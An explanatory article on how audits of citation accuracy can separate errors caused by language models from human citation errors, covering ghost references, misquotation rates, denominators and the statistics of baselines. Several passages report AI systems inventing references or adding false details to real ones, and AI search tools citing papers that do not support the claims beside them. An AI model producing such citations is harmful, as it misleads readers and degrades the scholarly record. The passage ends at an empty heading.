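# Separating AI-caused degradation from preexisting human error in audits of information quality

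## What it means to say that AI degraded a body of records

An audit of information quality systematically checks a body of records, such as scientific papers, court filings or encyclopedia articles, and produces an error rate. Auditors working in 2025 and 2026 found growing numbers of references to works that do not exist, and many people blamed language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. But authors misquoted and miscited their sources long before these programs existed, and the databases and software that auditors rely on have also changed. Measuring the total damage therefore does not establish how much of it AI caused.

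The librarian Aaron Tay describes a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic literature (Tay, 2025, *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*). The paper, "Education governance and datafication", was attributed to Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, real researchers who have written together on similar subjects. Google Scholar dated some of the citing papers to 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If those dates are right, the fake reference existed before ChatGPT could have invented it. Tay thought people had probably produced the early citations in the usual ways, such as copying from other reference lists or combining two similar papers into one reference. Tay also warned that the citing papers came from very poor sources, so their dates might be wrong.

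They were probably wrong. A reader who commented on Tay's essay checked the 44 citing works that Google Scholar then listed and could follow up 41 of them. All 41 dated from 31 December 2023 or later, almost all from 2025, and the journal's own records showed that the "2021" article was submitted in 2025. The reader also counted at least 30 different versions of the reference, including nine nonexistent Routledge books. Williamson (2026) recounts in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* that he first saw the paper cited as a 2021 article under his name alone, in a manuscript submitted to the journal he edits, and then as a 2022 article with Piattoeva in a different journal. People who copy from each other's lists tend to reproduce the same details, including mistakes, so this much variation suggests that a machine made up the reference afresh each time. The first guess may have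 been right, though the best evidence for it is one reader's comment.

Language models are prone to inventing references because they learn from text which words tend to follow which, and then produce likely continuations. When a user asks for references and the model has no search tool, it assembles plausible ones from patterns in its training data, as Tay explains. These usually recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords, according to Digital Humanities Now's summary of *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, a paper about the Williamson case. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they gave. Models with web search can still invent references, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations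 in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Specialised academic search tools do much better because they retrieve real records and can use ordinary code to check each citation against them. Tay examined 100 references from two such tools and found none that was invented.

### Kinds of error

A *citation error* is a mistake in the bibliographic details of a reference, such as a wrong author, year or page. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026), which checked references in papers on computing education, gives the example of a reference to a brain-imaging study by six authors. The reference names Krueger, Santander, Weimer and Leach but leaves out Huang and Liu, though a reader can still find the study.

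A *quotation error*, or misquotation, is a reference to a real source that does not support the claim it is cited for. Tay mentions that authors have misrepresented their sources when supporting the popular claim that most papers are never cited. Checking only whether a source exists will not catch this kind of error.

A *ghost reference* is a reference to a work that does not exist, whoever or whatever produced it. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) describes "The art of writing a scientific article", a nonexistent paper in a nonexistent journal that had almost 400 citations. Harzing's *The mystery of the phantom reference* explains that someone made up the reference to show authors how the publisher Elsevier wanted references formatted, so no language model was involved.

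A *hallucinated reference* is one that a language model invented or corrupted, so the term includes a claim about cause. Sometimes a person sees the model do this. According to Science News Explores' *Don't trust AI for help with citations, science-fair judges warn*, Jenna DeLuca, the scientific integrity officer of the society that runs a large student science fair, gave a chatbot a list of real references and asked it only to format them, but it added false details. Usually nobody sees the error being made, and the cause has to be inferred. Denny and colleagues found a 2025 paper that cites "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", a title they could not find anywhere in the literature. The citation also has "et al." in the middle of an author's name and gives a starting page on which no article begins. They can only infer from the appearance of this ghost reference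 that a model produced it, though the inference is probably a good one.

The same paper contains a reference that is harder to classify. It has the title of a real article but the wrong year and three authors who did not write it. Under these definitions it is a citation error because the work exists, and it is also a hallucinated reference if a model supplied the authors. Denny and colleagues present it as an example of hallucination. Zhao and colleagues look only for titles that do not exist, so their method would not flag it. Two audits of the same papers can therefore arrive at different counts even if neither makes a mistake.

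An *unmatched reference* is a reference that a checking procedure could not find, whether or not the work exists. Denny and colleagues tried to link 113,588 references to the records of the ACM, a large computing society and publisher, and 73,968 of them, or 65%, had no match. Most of these references are presumably sound, since researchers in the field also cite works that the ACM did not publish. Even when a search covers several databases, a reference may go unmatched because of a gap in an index or odd formatting. The Dutch research group Data School therefore counted a reference as a ghost only after a person had searched for the work and looked for it at the stated journal, volume and pages (*How we investigated ghost references in academic articles*, 2026). GPTZero, a company that sells a "hallucination checker" that flags any reference it cannot find or can match only in part, told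 Fortune (2026) that a human expert had reviewed every citation flagged in an analysis of papers from the AI conference NeurIPS. A reviewer can establish that a work does not exist, but this does not show who or what invented it.

### Existence, increase and cause

Reports on bad references often combine three claims: errors exist, the error rate rose, and AI caused the rise. One reference carefully confirmed to be wrong proves that errors exist. To show a rise, an auditor has to measure at least two periods in the same way. Showing that AI caused the rise takes more evidence, because many other things changed between the periods.

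Coverage of one of the 2026 audits shows how easily an increase in errors can be blamed on AI before its cause is established. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) report that one in 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023 contained a reference to a nonexistent work, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. They list uncritical use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, as possible sources of these references. They also noted that their analysis could not determine the cause, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The news site ThePrint nevertheless covered the audit under the heading "AI at fault".

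AI may have degraded a body of records even if the overall error rate stayed flat, because models could be adding invented references while better reference software removes an equal number of human errors.

### The missing comparison

To say that AI degraded a body of records is to compare the records with a counterfactual: what they would have looked like without AI use, all else as it was. Write *r* for the error rate that an auditor observes in, say, the papers of 2025, and *c* for the rate in the counterfactual. The effect of AI is then

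*r* − *c*

and nobody can observe *c*. Authors wrote the papers of 2025 once, in a world that had language models in it. Examining the errors one at a time does not get around this. Suppose an investigator proves that a model invented a certain reference. Without the model the author might have cited a real paper or no paper at all, but might also have copied a ghost reference from somebody else's list, and in that last case the error rate would have been the same.

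Auditors have to put an estimate in the place of *c*, and the usual choice is the baseline rate *b*, which they measure in papers from before language models could have contributed. Zhao and colleagues do this openly. In their audit "hallucinated citations" means the estimated excess of unmatched references above the earlier baseline, and they do not apply the label to individual references. What such an excess contains becomes clear when it is split in two:

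*r* − *b* = (*r* − *c*) + (*c* − *b*)

The left side is the excess rate, which an auditor can calculate. On the right, *r* − *c* is the effect of AI and *c* − *b* is the change that would have happened without it. The excess equals the effect of AI only if *c* − *b* is zero. If the unmatched rate rises from 1.0% to 1.6%, but poorer database coverage alone would have raised it to 1.4%, the excess is 0.6 percentage points and AI accounts for 0.2 of them. If the databases instead became more complete, the unmatched rate would have fallen without AI, and the excess understates AI's effect. Zhao and colleagues found that the unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022. This makes the baseline a more believable estimate of the counterfactual rate, but something else may still have changed afterwards.

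### Errors per what?

An error rate also depends on the denominator the auditor chooses. For example, a journal might publish 100 papers in each of two years. In the earlier year, each paper has 20 references, and four papers contain one ghost reference each. In the later year, each paper has 40 references, one paper contains six ghost references, and two others contain one each.

| | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
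|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 100 | 100 | none |
| References | 2,000 | 4,000 | doubled |
| Ghost references | 4 | 8 | doubled |
| Ghost references per 100 references | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |
| Ghost references per 100 papers | 4 | 8 | doubled |
| Papers with at least one | 4% | 3% | fell |

All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per reference measures how likely a given reference is to be a ghost. The rate per paper also rises when reference lists get longer, as they have in computing education, according to Denny and colleagues. The share of papers with any ghost reference measures how widely the problem has spread, but a paper with six ghost references counts the same as a paper with one.

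In real audits, the share of references that are fabricated can be much smaller than the share of papers that contain one. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked in 50 survey papers about language models. That is 0.14% of the references checked, but 8% of the papers had at least one, and two papers held 11 of the 13. The choice of measure also affects the size of a reported trend. The best-known figure from the letter by Topaz and colleagues, a more than twelvefold rise, is for fabricated references per paper. The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 to one in 277.

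### Rival explanations of a rise

Old human error can look new when more people look for it. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) notes that invented references have recently drawn much attention from research-misconduct investigators and journalists. This attention will raise the count of discovered cases even if authors make mistakes at the same rate as before. An audit can avoid this problem by searching old and new papers equally thoroughly.

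A detector can make far more mistakes than there are errors to count. İlter published a figure of 17.0% for the same 50 papers before arriving at 0.14%. Most of the 17.0% came from software that misread the text of PDF files. If a detector makes mistakes at a constant rate, they largely cancel out when an auditor subtracts one year's error rate from another's. But if it misreads newer papers more often, the extra mistakes look like a rise in errors.

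Index drift is change over time in what a bibliographic database covers or how it matches references. Recent papers cite recent work, so a database that is slow to add new publications will leave many real references unmatched. Indexes can also make ghost references look real. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and it dated one such entry 2021, which made a recent error appear to predate ChatGPT.

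The population of authors and papers may also have changed. If a database begins to cover journals with weaker review, or if paper mills submit more manuscripts, the average error rate rises even though no author has become less careful. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), Topaz and colleagues named paper-mill activity and changes in journal indexing as possible contributors to the rise they measured. This explanation is hard to separate from the claim that AI caused the rise, because paper mills can use language models to write more papers. Whether the errors in those extra papers count as damage done by AI depends on whether the papers would have been written without it.

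## Misquotation: real sources that do not support the claim

Medical researchers have been counting misquotations since 1985. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong. In this literature, a "quotation" is any passage that cites a source for a claim, whether or not it repeats the source's words. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so ChatGPT can have caused almost none of the errors. However, auditing a batch of recent papers and comparing the result with 16.9% cannot show that misquotation has risen, because the error rate already varied too much between studies before AI and depends too much on how auditors count.

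### What raters count as wrong

Auditors usually separate major errors from minor ones, as De Lacey, Record and Wade did in the 1985 study that began this research. One paper they checked stated that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, but the sources it cited did not mention the syndrome. This is a major error because the sources give the claim no support. A minor error leaves the source's meaning mostly unchanged. For example, another paper referred to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

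Many auditors also count secondary quotations, in which an author cites a source, such as a review article, for a finding it took from elsewhere. The claim may be true, but readers who look up the source will not find the original evidence there. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 8.0% of quotations contain a major error, 7.8% contain a minor error, and 5.3% are secondary. These figures do not add up to 16.9% because each comes from a different set of studies.

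Some misquotations fit neither grade well. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that used three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies". One of the cited studies had only counted how many focus groups other researchers used, which ranged from 1 to 96, without recommending a number. The researchers who did that count later examined articles citing it and found the same misreading in about half.

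To grade a quotation, a rater looks up the source and judges whether it supports the claim. In the better studies, two raters do this independently and then settle their disagreements. Only seven of the 46 studies reported agreement between raters, with an average kappa of 0.73. Kappa is 0 if raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

A kappa of 0.73 is good by the usual standards, but it allows quite different error rates. Suppose two raters each find fault with 17 of 100 quotations. At a kappa of 0.73, they agree on about 13 of those, and each flags about four that the other passes. An auditor who counts only the quotations both raters flagged gets an error rate of about 13%, while one who counts those either rater flagged gets about 21%.

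Raters agree less about minor errors. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier review of the same kind, mentions one study that reported agreement on minor errors separately, with a kappa of only 0.26. It also gives an example of a borderline judgement. If a paper says that psychiatrists have long debated a question and cites two contributions to the debate, a strict rater could object that neither source shows that the debate has been long. Baethge had let such quotations pass in an earlier audit.

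### Dividing by references or by quotations

The 2015 review put the error rate at 25.4%. Ten years later, Baethge and Jergas recalculated it from the same 28 studies and got 17.0%. The rate fell because they changed the denominator, not because the audited papers quoted their sources more carefully.

Most auditors pick references from a paper's reference list and then check the places where the text cites them. Papers often cite a source more than once. The average was 1.56 times in the studies that reported it, so 100 references correspond to about 156 quotations. If 25 of those quotations are wrong, an auditor who divides by references gets an error rate of 25%, and one who divides by quotations gets 16%. Many early studies divided by references but called the result a percentage of quotations.

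Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, had already pointed out that the error rate depends on whether errors are divided by references or by quotations. The 15 studies in that review contained 804 errors, or 24.1% of the 3,337 references but only 14.5% of an estimated 5,535 quotations. Mogull also excluded secondary quotations where the data allowed, because they break a rule of good practice but don't necessarily get a fact wrong. The 14.5% therefore measures something slightly narrower than the 16.9% reported by Baethge and Jergas.

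The correction may understate the error rate. Many of the older studies recorded at most one error per reference, even if the paper cited that reference three times. Dividing such a count by all the quotations treats any further errors as correct quotations. Baethge and Jergas call their method conservative for this reason. In the 22 studies for which they had to estimate the number of quotations, the error rate was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the other 24. The true rate before AI may therefore have been closer to one in five than one in six.

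### How much studies differ

The 95% confidence interval around the 16.9% runs from 14.1% to 20.0% and describes the average over all studies. For an auditor planning one new study, the relevant figure is the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the error rate of another study of the same kind should fall, which runs from 5% to 46%. An audit of papers from 2026 that found 30% of quotations wrong would be well above the average, but if error rates are spread out as Baethge and Jergas's model assumes, about one study in seven would have found 30% or more before language models were available.

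Some of this spread probably comes from the choice of journals. Mogull compares two audits of orthopaedic journals that used very similar methods, one covering papers from 2007 and 2008 and the other papers from 2009. Mogull recalculated their error rates as 34.2% and 17.9%. In the two journals that both audits covered, the rates nearly matched: 22.8% and 20.0% in one, 15.8% and 16.2% in the other. The twofold difference may therefore have come from the journals that only one audit included. Choosing journals with similar impact factors, which measure how often a journal's papers are cited, would not solve the problem, since impact factor explains only 7.5% of the variation in error rates according to Baethge and Jergas.

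Quotation error rates can also change a lot over time without AI. Rente, Armstrong and colleagues (2018) report in *Reference errors in otolaryngology—head & neck surgery literature* that 17% of references in ear, nose and throat journals had quotation errors in 1997 and 9% in 2017. An auditor who found a rate of 13% in these journals now could report a marked rise since 2017 or a marked fall since 1997, and would have to justify the choice of baseline.

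Baethge and Jergas looked for a time trend across all 46 studies and found none. The estimated slope was close to zero, but at the ends of its 95% confidence interval, an error rate of 17% would rise to about 20% or fall to about 13% in ten years. The meta-analysis therefore gives no reason to think that misquotation was getting more common before AI, but it cannot rule out a slow rise of a few percentage points.

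### How large a study would have to be

A better design is to have the same raters check papers from the same journals in both periods. The raters should grade the old papers afresh, because reusing grades from an earlier audit would bring back differences between raters. Ideally they should not know when a paper appeared, because they might search harder for mistakes in papers that AI could have helped write.

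Such a study has to be large. Suppose that the error rate was 17% before AI and is 20% now. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of quotations needed in each period is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the old error rate and *p*₂ the new one. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. With 0.17 and 0.20 this gives

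*n* = 7.84 × (0.1411 + 0.1600) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,600

or about 5,200 quotations altogether. The median study in the meta-analysis had 235. With 235 quotations from each period, an auditor would have roughly one chance in eight of detecting a rise from 17% to 20%. The new rate would have to reach about 28% before a study of that size had an 80% chance of noticing.

Even 2,600 is too low, because the formula treats every quotation as independent. Careless authors make several mistakes in one paper, so an auditor learns less from ten quotations in a single paper than from one quotation in each of ten papers. If the auditor takes ten from each paper, and the correlation between quotations in the same paper is only 0.05, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 3,800 quotations per period. Mistakes by the raters would increase it further.

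Even if such a study detected a rise, AI might not be the cause. Liu and colleagues found a paper about organic materials in electronics that cites a study of moth pheromones. Thousands of other unrelated papers also cite the moth study because of a fault in the system that links a paper's digital identifier to its record. An auditor who sampled many of those papers would see a jump in major errors that neither chatbots nor careless reading had caused.

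### Checks of claim support since 2023

*Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed recent hand count. Five life sciences students checked 3,063 citations of 100 highly cited biomedical papers and found errors in 39.2% of them. That is more than double the 16.9% figure, but 13.6 percentage points come from a new category called "etiquette", for citations that leave it unclear what the author is taking from the source, often because several sources share one bracket. Without that category the rate is 25.6%. Agreement between the students was low, with an average kappa of 0.18 in the first round of grading and 0.31 in the second. The sample was also unusual, since it consisted of citations to famous papers, mostly in articles that cited the same paper several times.

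Sarol and colleagues misquote Jergas and Baethge's 2015 review. They write that the review found a quotation error in 25.4% of medical articles, but the figure is a share of references. If a quarter of all references are misquoted, nearly every article with a long reference list has at least one error.

Checking by hand is slow, and a study of 5,000 or more quotations would be much easier with software that could grade old and new papers in the same way. When Sarol and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-4 in February 2024, it recognised most of the accurate citations but only a few of the inaccurate ones. Current models do far better, at least on an easier test. Liu and colleagues gave eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, a set of 1,453 citations together with the relevant passage from each source. With reasoning switched on, the models scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 at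 telling correct citations from incorrect ones. The score, macro-F1, falls with both missed errors and false alarms. The models were much worse at naming the type of error, with a best score of 60.

These scores do not carry over directly to published papers. Annotators created the test's incorrect citations by deliberately distorting correct ones, so the test has no error rate of its own to compare with 16.9%. In almost half of the incorrect citations, the passage contained nothing to support the claim, and the models recognised these most easily. They did worst where a citation stretched or narrowed the source's findings, or where the source supported only part of the claim. They also had trouble with wrong names because they tended to correct the name in their reasoning and then judge the corrected version.

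A checker for real papers also has to obtain the sources and find the right passage in them. In *RefVerifier*, Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) could get the full text of only 57.6% of references from open-access copies. Their program located the relevant evidence 98% of the time in abstracts but 68% of the time in complete papers. Incomplete access could distort a comparison between periods. If recent papers cite more open-access work than older ones, the checker will examine a different mix of sources in each period, and the error rate may change for that reason alone.

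*BibAgent* (2026) describes a system that infers what a paywalled source contains from the consensus among later papers that cite it. This should work when the later authors have read the source, but if they have copied a mistaken claim from each other without reading it, the consensus will confirm the mistake.

Automated checkers and the older studies do not share a definition of a serious error. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) classifies a citation that gets specific values wrong as a major error, whereas De Lacey and colleagues graded the error in their 42-patients example as minor. Comparing the rate of major errors in the older studies with this checker's output would therefore show some increase even if authors' accuracy had not changed.

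### Misquotation by AI tools

AI tools that search the literature mostly cite papers that exist, but those papers often fail to support the claims they are cited for. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built from unsolved biomedical research questions, three models produced 4,649 citations with genuine identifiers. Of the cited papers, 37.4% fully supported the claim next to them, 46.7% supported it in part, and 15.9% were the wrong paper. The wrong-paper rate was 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4, 20.2% for Qwen3.6, and 56.7% for GLM-5.1, though GLM-5.1 had only 97 citations.

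Grading and question difficulty may account for part of the gap between the 15.9% and the 8.0% of major errors in the medical literature, so the figures don't show that these tools misquote twice as often as people do. Another AI model graded the tools' citations, and when a second model, Opus, graded the same citations, the share of wrong papers fell to 10.6%. The questions were also harder than usual. A paper that fully supports an answer to an unsolved question may not exist, whereas medical authors often cite well-known facts. For a fair comparison, people would have to answer the same questions and have their citations graded by the same model.

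The result matters for audits of the published record. As chatbots with search replace those without it, authors who rely on them will probably insert fewer ghost references and more real papers that do not support the text's claims. Zhao and colleagues checked only whether cited works exist, and an audit like theirs would then show an improvement while misquotation got worse. Nobody yet knows how many of these errors reach print, since authors may catch them first.

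### One checker for old and new papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the comparison needed for misquotation, though it covers a different kind of error. The researchers built a checker from GPT-5, with one copy of the model looking for mistakes and another removing false alarms, and ran it on 2,500 AI papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. The checker looked for technical mistakes with a clear right answer, such as faulty proofs, wrong calculations and tables that contradict the text. The average number of mistakes flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The average also rose for ICLR papers, from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025, and for TMLR papers, from 5.0 in 2022–23 to 5.5 in 2025.

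Because the checker stayed the same, stricter checking cannot explain the rise. Longer papers might explain it, because NeurIPS only recently began requiring appendices in the main file. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the NeurIPS analysis on the first ten pages of each paper, and the number of mistakes still rose.

The researchers also tested the checker. Human experts confirmed 263 (83.2%) of the 316 mistakes it flagged in 60 papers, and it caught 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted in copies of their own papers. They did not report these figures by year, so the checker could have raised more false alarms on recent papers. But if 83.2% of its flags were correct in 2021, that share would have had to fall to about 54% by 2025 for false alarms to account for the whole increase at NeurIPS. The checker could also have missed more mistakes in recent papers. It had no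 search tool and caught some mistakes from memory, such as a 2018 paper's hundredfold overstatement of the size of a well-known dataset, and its memory may contain less about the datasets in recent papers.

The increase in technical mistakes is therefore probably real, but Bianchi and colleagues did not measure whether the papers' authors had used AI. They point instead to deadlines, overworked reviewers and the growth of the field. ICLR received 1,013 submissions in 2018 and 19,619 for 2026, and papers in a field growing this fast might contain more mistakes even if no one used chatbots.

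No study found so far has measured misquotation by applying the same check of claim support to papers from before and after ChatGPT. The older papers are still available, so an auditor could measure the baseline directly instead of taking it from older audits. The auditor could grade a few thousand quotations from each period with a single checker, have people verify a sample from both, and compare only sources whose full text is equally easy to get.

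## Citation errors and ghost references before language models

Researchers were already counting citation errors in the 1970s, about a decade before the first studies of misquotation. In 1989 James Sweetland pooled four large studies from the 1970s and found an error of some kind in 28% of references and an error in an author's name in 15%, according to *Accuracy of Cited References* (Buchanan, 2006). Buchanan also gives a figure of 7% for errors that made a source hard to find, but the wording could mean 7% of references or 7% of the errors, which would be about 2% of references. Either way, most of the errors did not make the source hard to find.

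If an auditor counts every wrong detail in a citation, the baseline error rate from before language models is so high that a few invented references would barely change it. The baseline for references to works that do not exist is much lower.

### What counts as an error

Later studies report very different rates, partly because they checked different details. Most of the figures in this table come from Buchanan's review.

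| Details checked | Journals | References with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Journal title, year, volume and pages | Most journals studied | 2–4% |
| | A surgery journal | 10% |
| | Nursing journals | 15% |
| The same, plus the author's name | Nine analytical chemistry journals | 0.7–6.6% |
| | Three core chemistry journals | 9% |
| | An astrophysics journal | 12% |
| | 34 biological and medical journals | 15% |
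| All details, including the article's title | Three library science journals | 22% |
| | A paediatric surgery journal | 27% |
| | Five social work journals | 41% |
| | Four anaesthesia journals | 44–56% |

The paediatric surgery figure comes from *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS* (Mohta, 2008), which found errors in 29 of 106 references. Most of these errors were in co-authors' names. Only 13 concerned the first author, journal, year, volume or first page, so an auditor who counted only these would have reported an error rate of 12% or less for the same references.

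In *Giving Credit*, Genzinger and Wills reviewed 54 studies and found citation error rates from 8% to 66.7%. They also checked 472 references in library science journals from 2013 and found 122 errors, which they reported as an error rate of 25.8%. Because some references had more than one error, the share with at least one was lower, at 22%.

### Which errors hide the source

Genzinger and Wills also tested whether readers could still find the cited articles. They searched Google for each title as the reference gave it, added other details where necessary, and found all 472. One reference omitted the subtitle, and the remaining title, "Purchasing E-Books in Libraries", was too generic to find the article until they added the journal's name. In four other cases, the title alone brought up the article, but adding the author's misspelled name kept it from appearing.

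How serious a citation error is depends on how the reader searches for the source. A wrong volume number could send someone to the wrong shelf of a library, but it makes no difference to someone who pastes the title into Google. Auditors have never agreed on a list of serious errors. Genzinger and Wills mention one study that treated a wrong year as a major error and another that treated it as minor.

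Buchanan checked whether Science Citation Index Expanded, a large citation database, had linked 5,460 references in chemistry articles to its records of the cited works. About 9% of the references had no link. Authors' errors explained the missing link in 5.0% of all references, and the database's own errors explained it in 3.6%, so some correct references went unlinked. The database had also corrected nearly half of the authors' errors, which allowed many faulty references to be linked.

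In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references in papers published at eight computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They checked only titles, as Zhao and colleagues did, which keeps most ordinary citation errors out of the count. Their software flagged a reference if its title was less than 90% similar to the closest title it could find, and people then checked every flagged reference. In each year up to 2024, fewer than 1% of papers contained a reference that the checkers confirmed as invalid.

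### What misprints reveal about copying

Many authors copy references from other people's lists instead of from the source. *Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) estimates how many from repeated misprints. Its main example is a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page number or year, but there were only 45 different misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times.

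There are thousands of ways to get a four-digit page number wrong, so two authors who make independent mistakes will rarely make the same one. If a misprint appears twice, the second author probably copied it. Of the *T* = 196 misprinted citations, *D* = 45 were the first of their kind and the other 151 were repeats. Simkin and Roychowdhury initially give the authors of the 45 the benefit of the doubt and assume that they worked from the original paper. The share of authors who used the original is then

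*R* ≈ *D*/*T* = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

So far this covers only authors whose citations contain a misprint. A simpler derivation in *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) extends it to everyone else. On average, authors repeated each new misprint 151/45 ≈ 3.36 times. People who copy a reference do not know whether it contains a misprint, so they should copy correct references just as often. For every reference taken from the original there are then 3.36 copies, which gives

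*R* = 1/(1 + 3.36) ≈ 0.23

This version also works if some of the people who introduced misprints had never seen the original.

Two corrections lower the estimate. Authors who copy a correct reference can add a misprint of their own, and with *N* = 4,301 citations in total, allowing for this gives

*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*) = 0.2296 × 4,105/4,256 ≈ 0.22

This formula assumes that the share of misprinted citations has settled at its long-run level, but the earliest citers had no misprints to copy, and the share was still rising. Correcting for that lowers *R* to 0.17, which would mean that about five in six authors copied the reference.

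In a follow-up, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury applied the method to 12 physics papers. The simple ratio of distinct misprints to total misprints (*D*/*T*) ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. They give the average as 27%, which is the ratio for all 12 papers combined (248/914). Two of the papers account for half of the misprints. If each paper counts equally, the average is 35%.

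### Objections to the misprint method

Some repeated misprints come from authors who reuse their own reference lists. Leaving out 39 repeats in papers that shared an author raises the simple estimate for the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper from 23% to 29%. The database that Simkin and Roychowdhury used also introduced some misprints. They checked 88 of the misprinted citations in the original articles, and 16 were correct there.

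Critics also pointed out that some misprints are more likely than others, so different authors may make the same one by chance. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that there are more than 50 likely ways to misprint a typical reference, such as getting one digit wrong or swapping two. With 50 equally likely misprints, each should account for about four of the 196 recorded, so chance cannot explain one that appears 78 times.

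Coincidence could explain some of the rarer repeated misprints. About 30 of the 45 distinct misprints were simple slips. If there were 50 equally likely slips, authors would have to make about 45 to produce 30 different ones. Around 15 of the repeats would then be coincidences, and the estimate would rise from 23% to about 31%. Even so, most of the misprints would be copies.

Inferring that citers did not read a paper is harder than inferring that they copied its citation, because an author can read a paper closely and still copy its details from a convenient list. The 2003 paper's abstract states that only about 20% of citers read the original, and Tay repeats this estimate. Simkin and Roychowdhury think that readers rarely copied citations, because someone with the paper at hand had little to gain from it, but they concede that they cannot prove this. They also count anyone who consulted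 the original or a trusted database as a "reader".

Whether the copiers had read the paper matters little for an audit of errors, because copying is enough to spread a mistake. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe other evidence of copying from a 1983 study by Broadus. A well-known book gave the wrong title for one of its sources, and of 148 papers that cited both the book and that source, 34 (23%) repeated the wrong title. The true share of copiers was probably higher, since others may have copied from lists that had the title right.

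### Ghosts that people made

Copied citations can keep a nonexistent author in the literature. In 1887 the Prague professor Jaroslav Hlava published a Czech paper, "O Uplavici" ("About Dysentery"). A German abstract replaced Hlava's name with the title, and scientists then cited a "Dr. Uplavici" for about fifty years, as Dunea (2019) recounts in *Dr. Uplavici's studies on amebic dysentery*. Hlava's paper was real, so this was a citation error and not a ghost reference.

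Authors can also create a ghost reference by mixing up two real papers. Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on information retrieval, published "A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing" with two colleagues in 1975, and a related article in another journal the same year. Many authors cite "A Vector Space Model for Information Retrieval", an overview that does not exist. *The Most Influential Paper Gerard Salton Never Wrote* (Dubin, 2004) reports this citation in the work of Salton's close colleagues and even in a few late papers that list Salton as a co-author.

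Dubin thinks the mistake caught on because researchers assumed that an overview of the model must have appeared around 1975. People, like language models, can therefore come up with a reference because it sounds as if it should exist. The bibliography site BibBase lists Salton, Wong and Yang (1975), *A vector space model for information retrieval*, with the volume and pages of the real indexing paper, so a reader who follows them will find a real article with a slightly different title.

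"The art of writing a scientific article" is a made-up reference that Elsevier used as a formatting example, with van der Geer as first author. Harzing found that it probably got into print through a conference's submission template, which authors were supposed to overwrite with their own text. The template's last page had a sample reference list, and some authors apparently forgot to delete the van der Geer entry. Nearly 90% of the papers citing it were in conference proceedings, most of them in Elsevier's Procedia series. Even in Procedia, fewer than 0.5% of roughly 85,000 papers contained it.

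Forgetfulness does not explain every case. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, found 19 journal articles from 2018 and 2019 that listed the reference, and could read 11 in full. Three never cited it in the text, as one would expect if someone had forgotten to delete it. The other eight cited it to support statements unrelated to scientific writing.

Harzing suspects that numbered references are part of the cause, perhaps together with a software fault. In six of the eight articles, the van der Geer reference was number 1 in the list. A leftover reference in that position could take the number of the author's real first source, and neither the author nor an editor would notice the error from a "[1]" in the text.

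Some ghost references remain unexplained. A paper from the 2022 USENIX Security conference cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from the 2021 OSDI conference. The citation lists no authors, and Xu and colleagues found no such paper in the complete OSDI proceedings. The citing paper came out before ChatGPT, so a person probably made the mistake. One guess is that its authors knew of a manuscript that was never published at OSDI.

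Other cited works may exist but be inaccessible to auditors. Xu and colleagues found a 2024 paper that cites a 2018 article on using thermal maps to detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to computer chips. The article appears only in Google Scholar's citation records, and the same group of researchers keeps citing it. Xu and colleagues suspect that it is an internal or restricted document, but still count it as a ghost. If the document exists, the reference to it is unmatched, not a ghost.

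### Errors spread by a "cite" button

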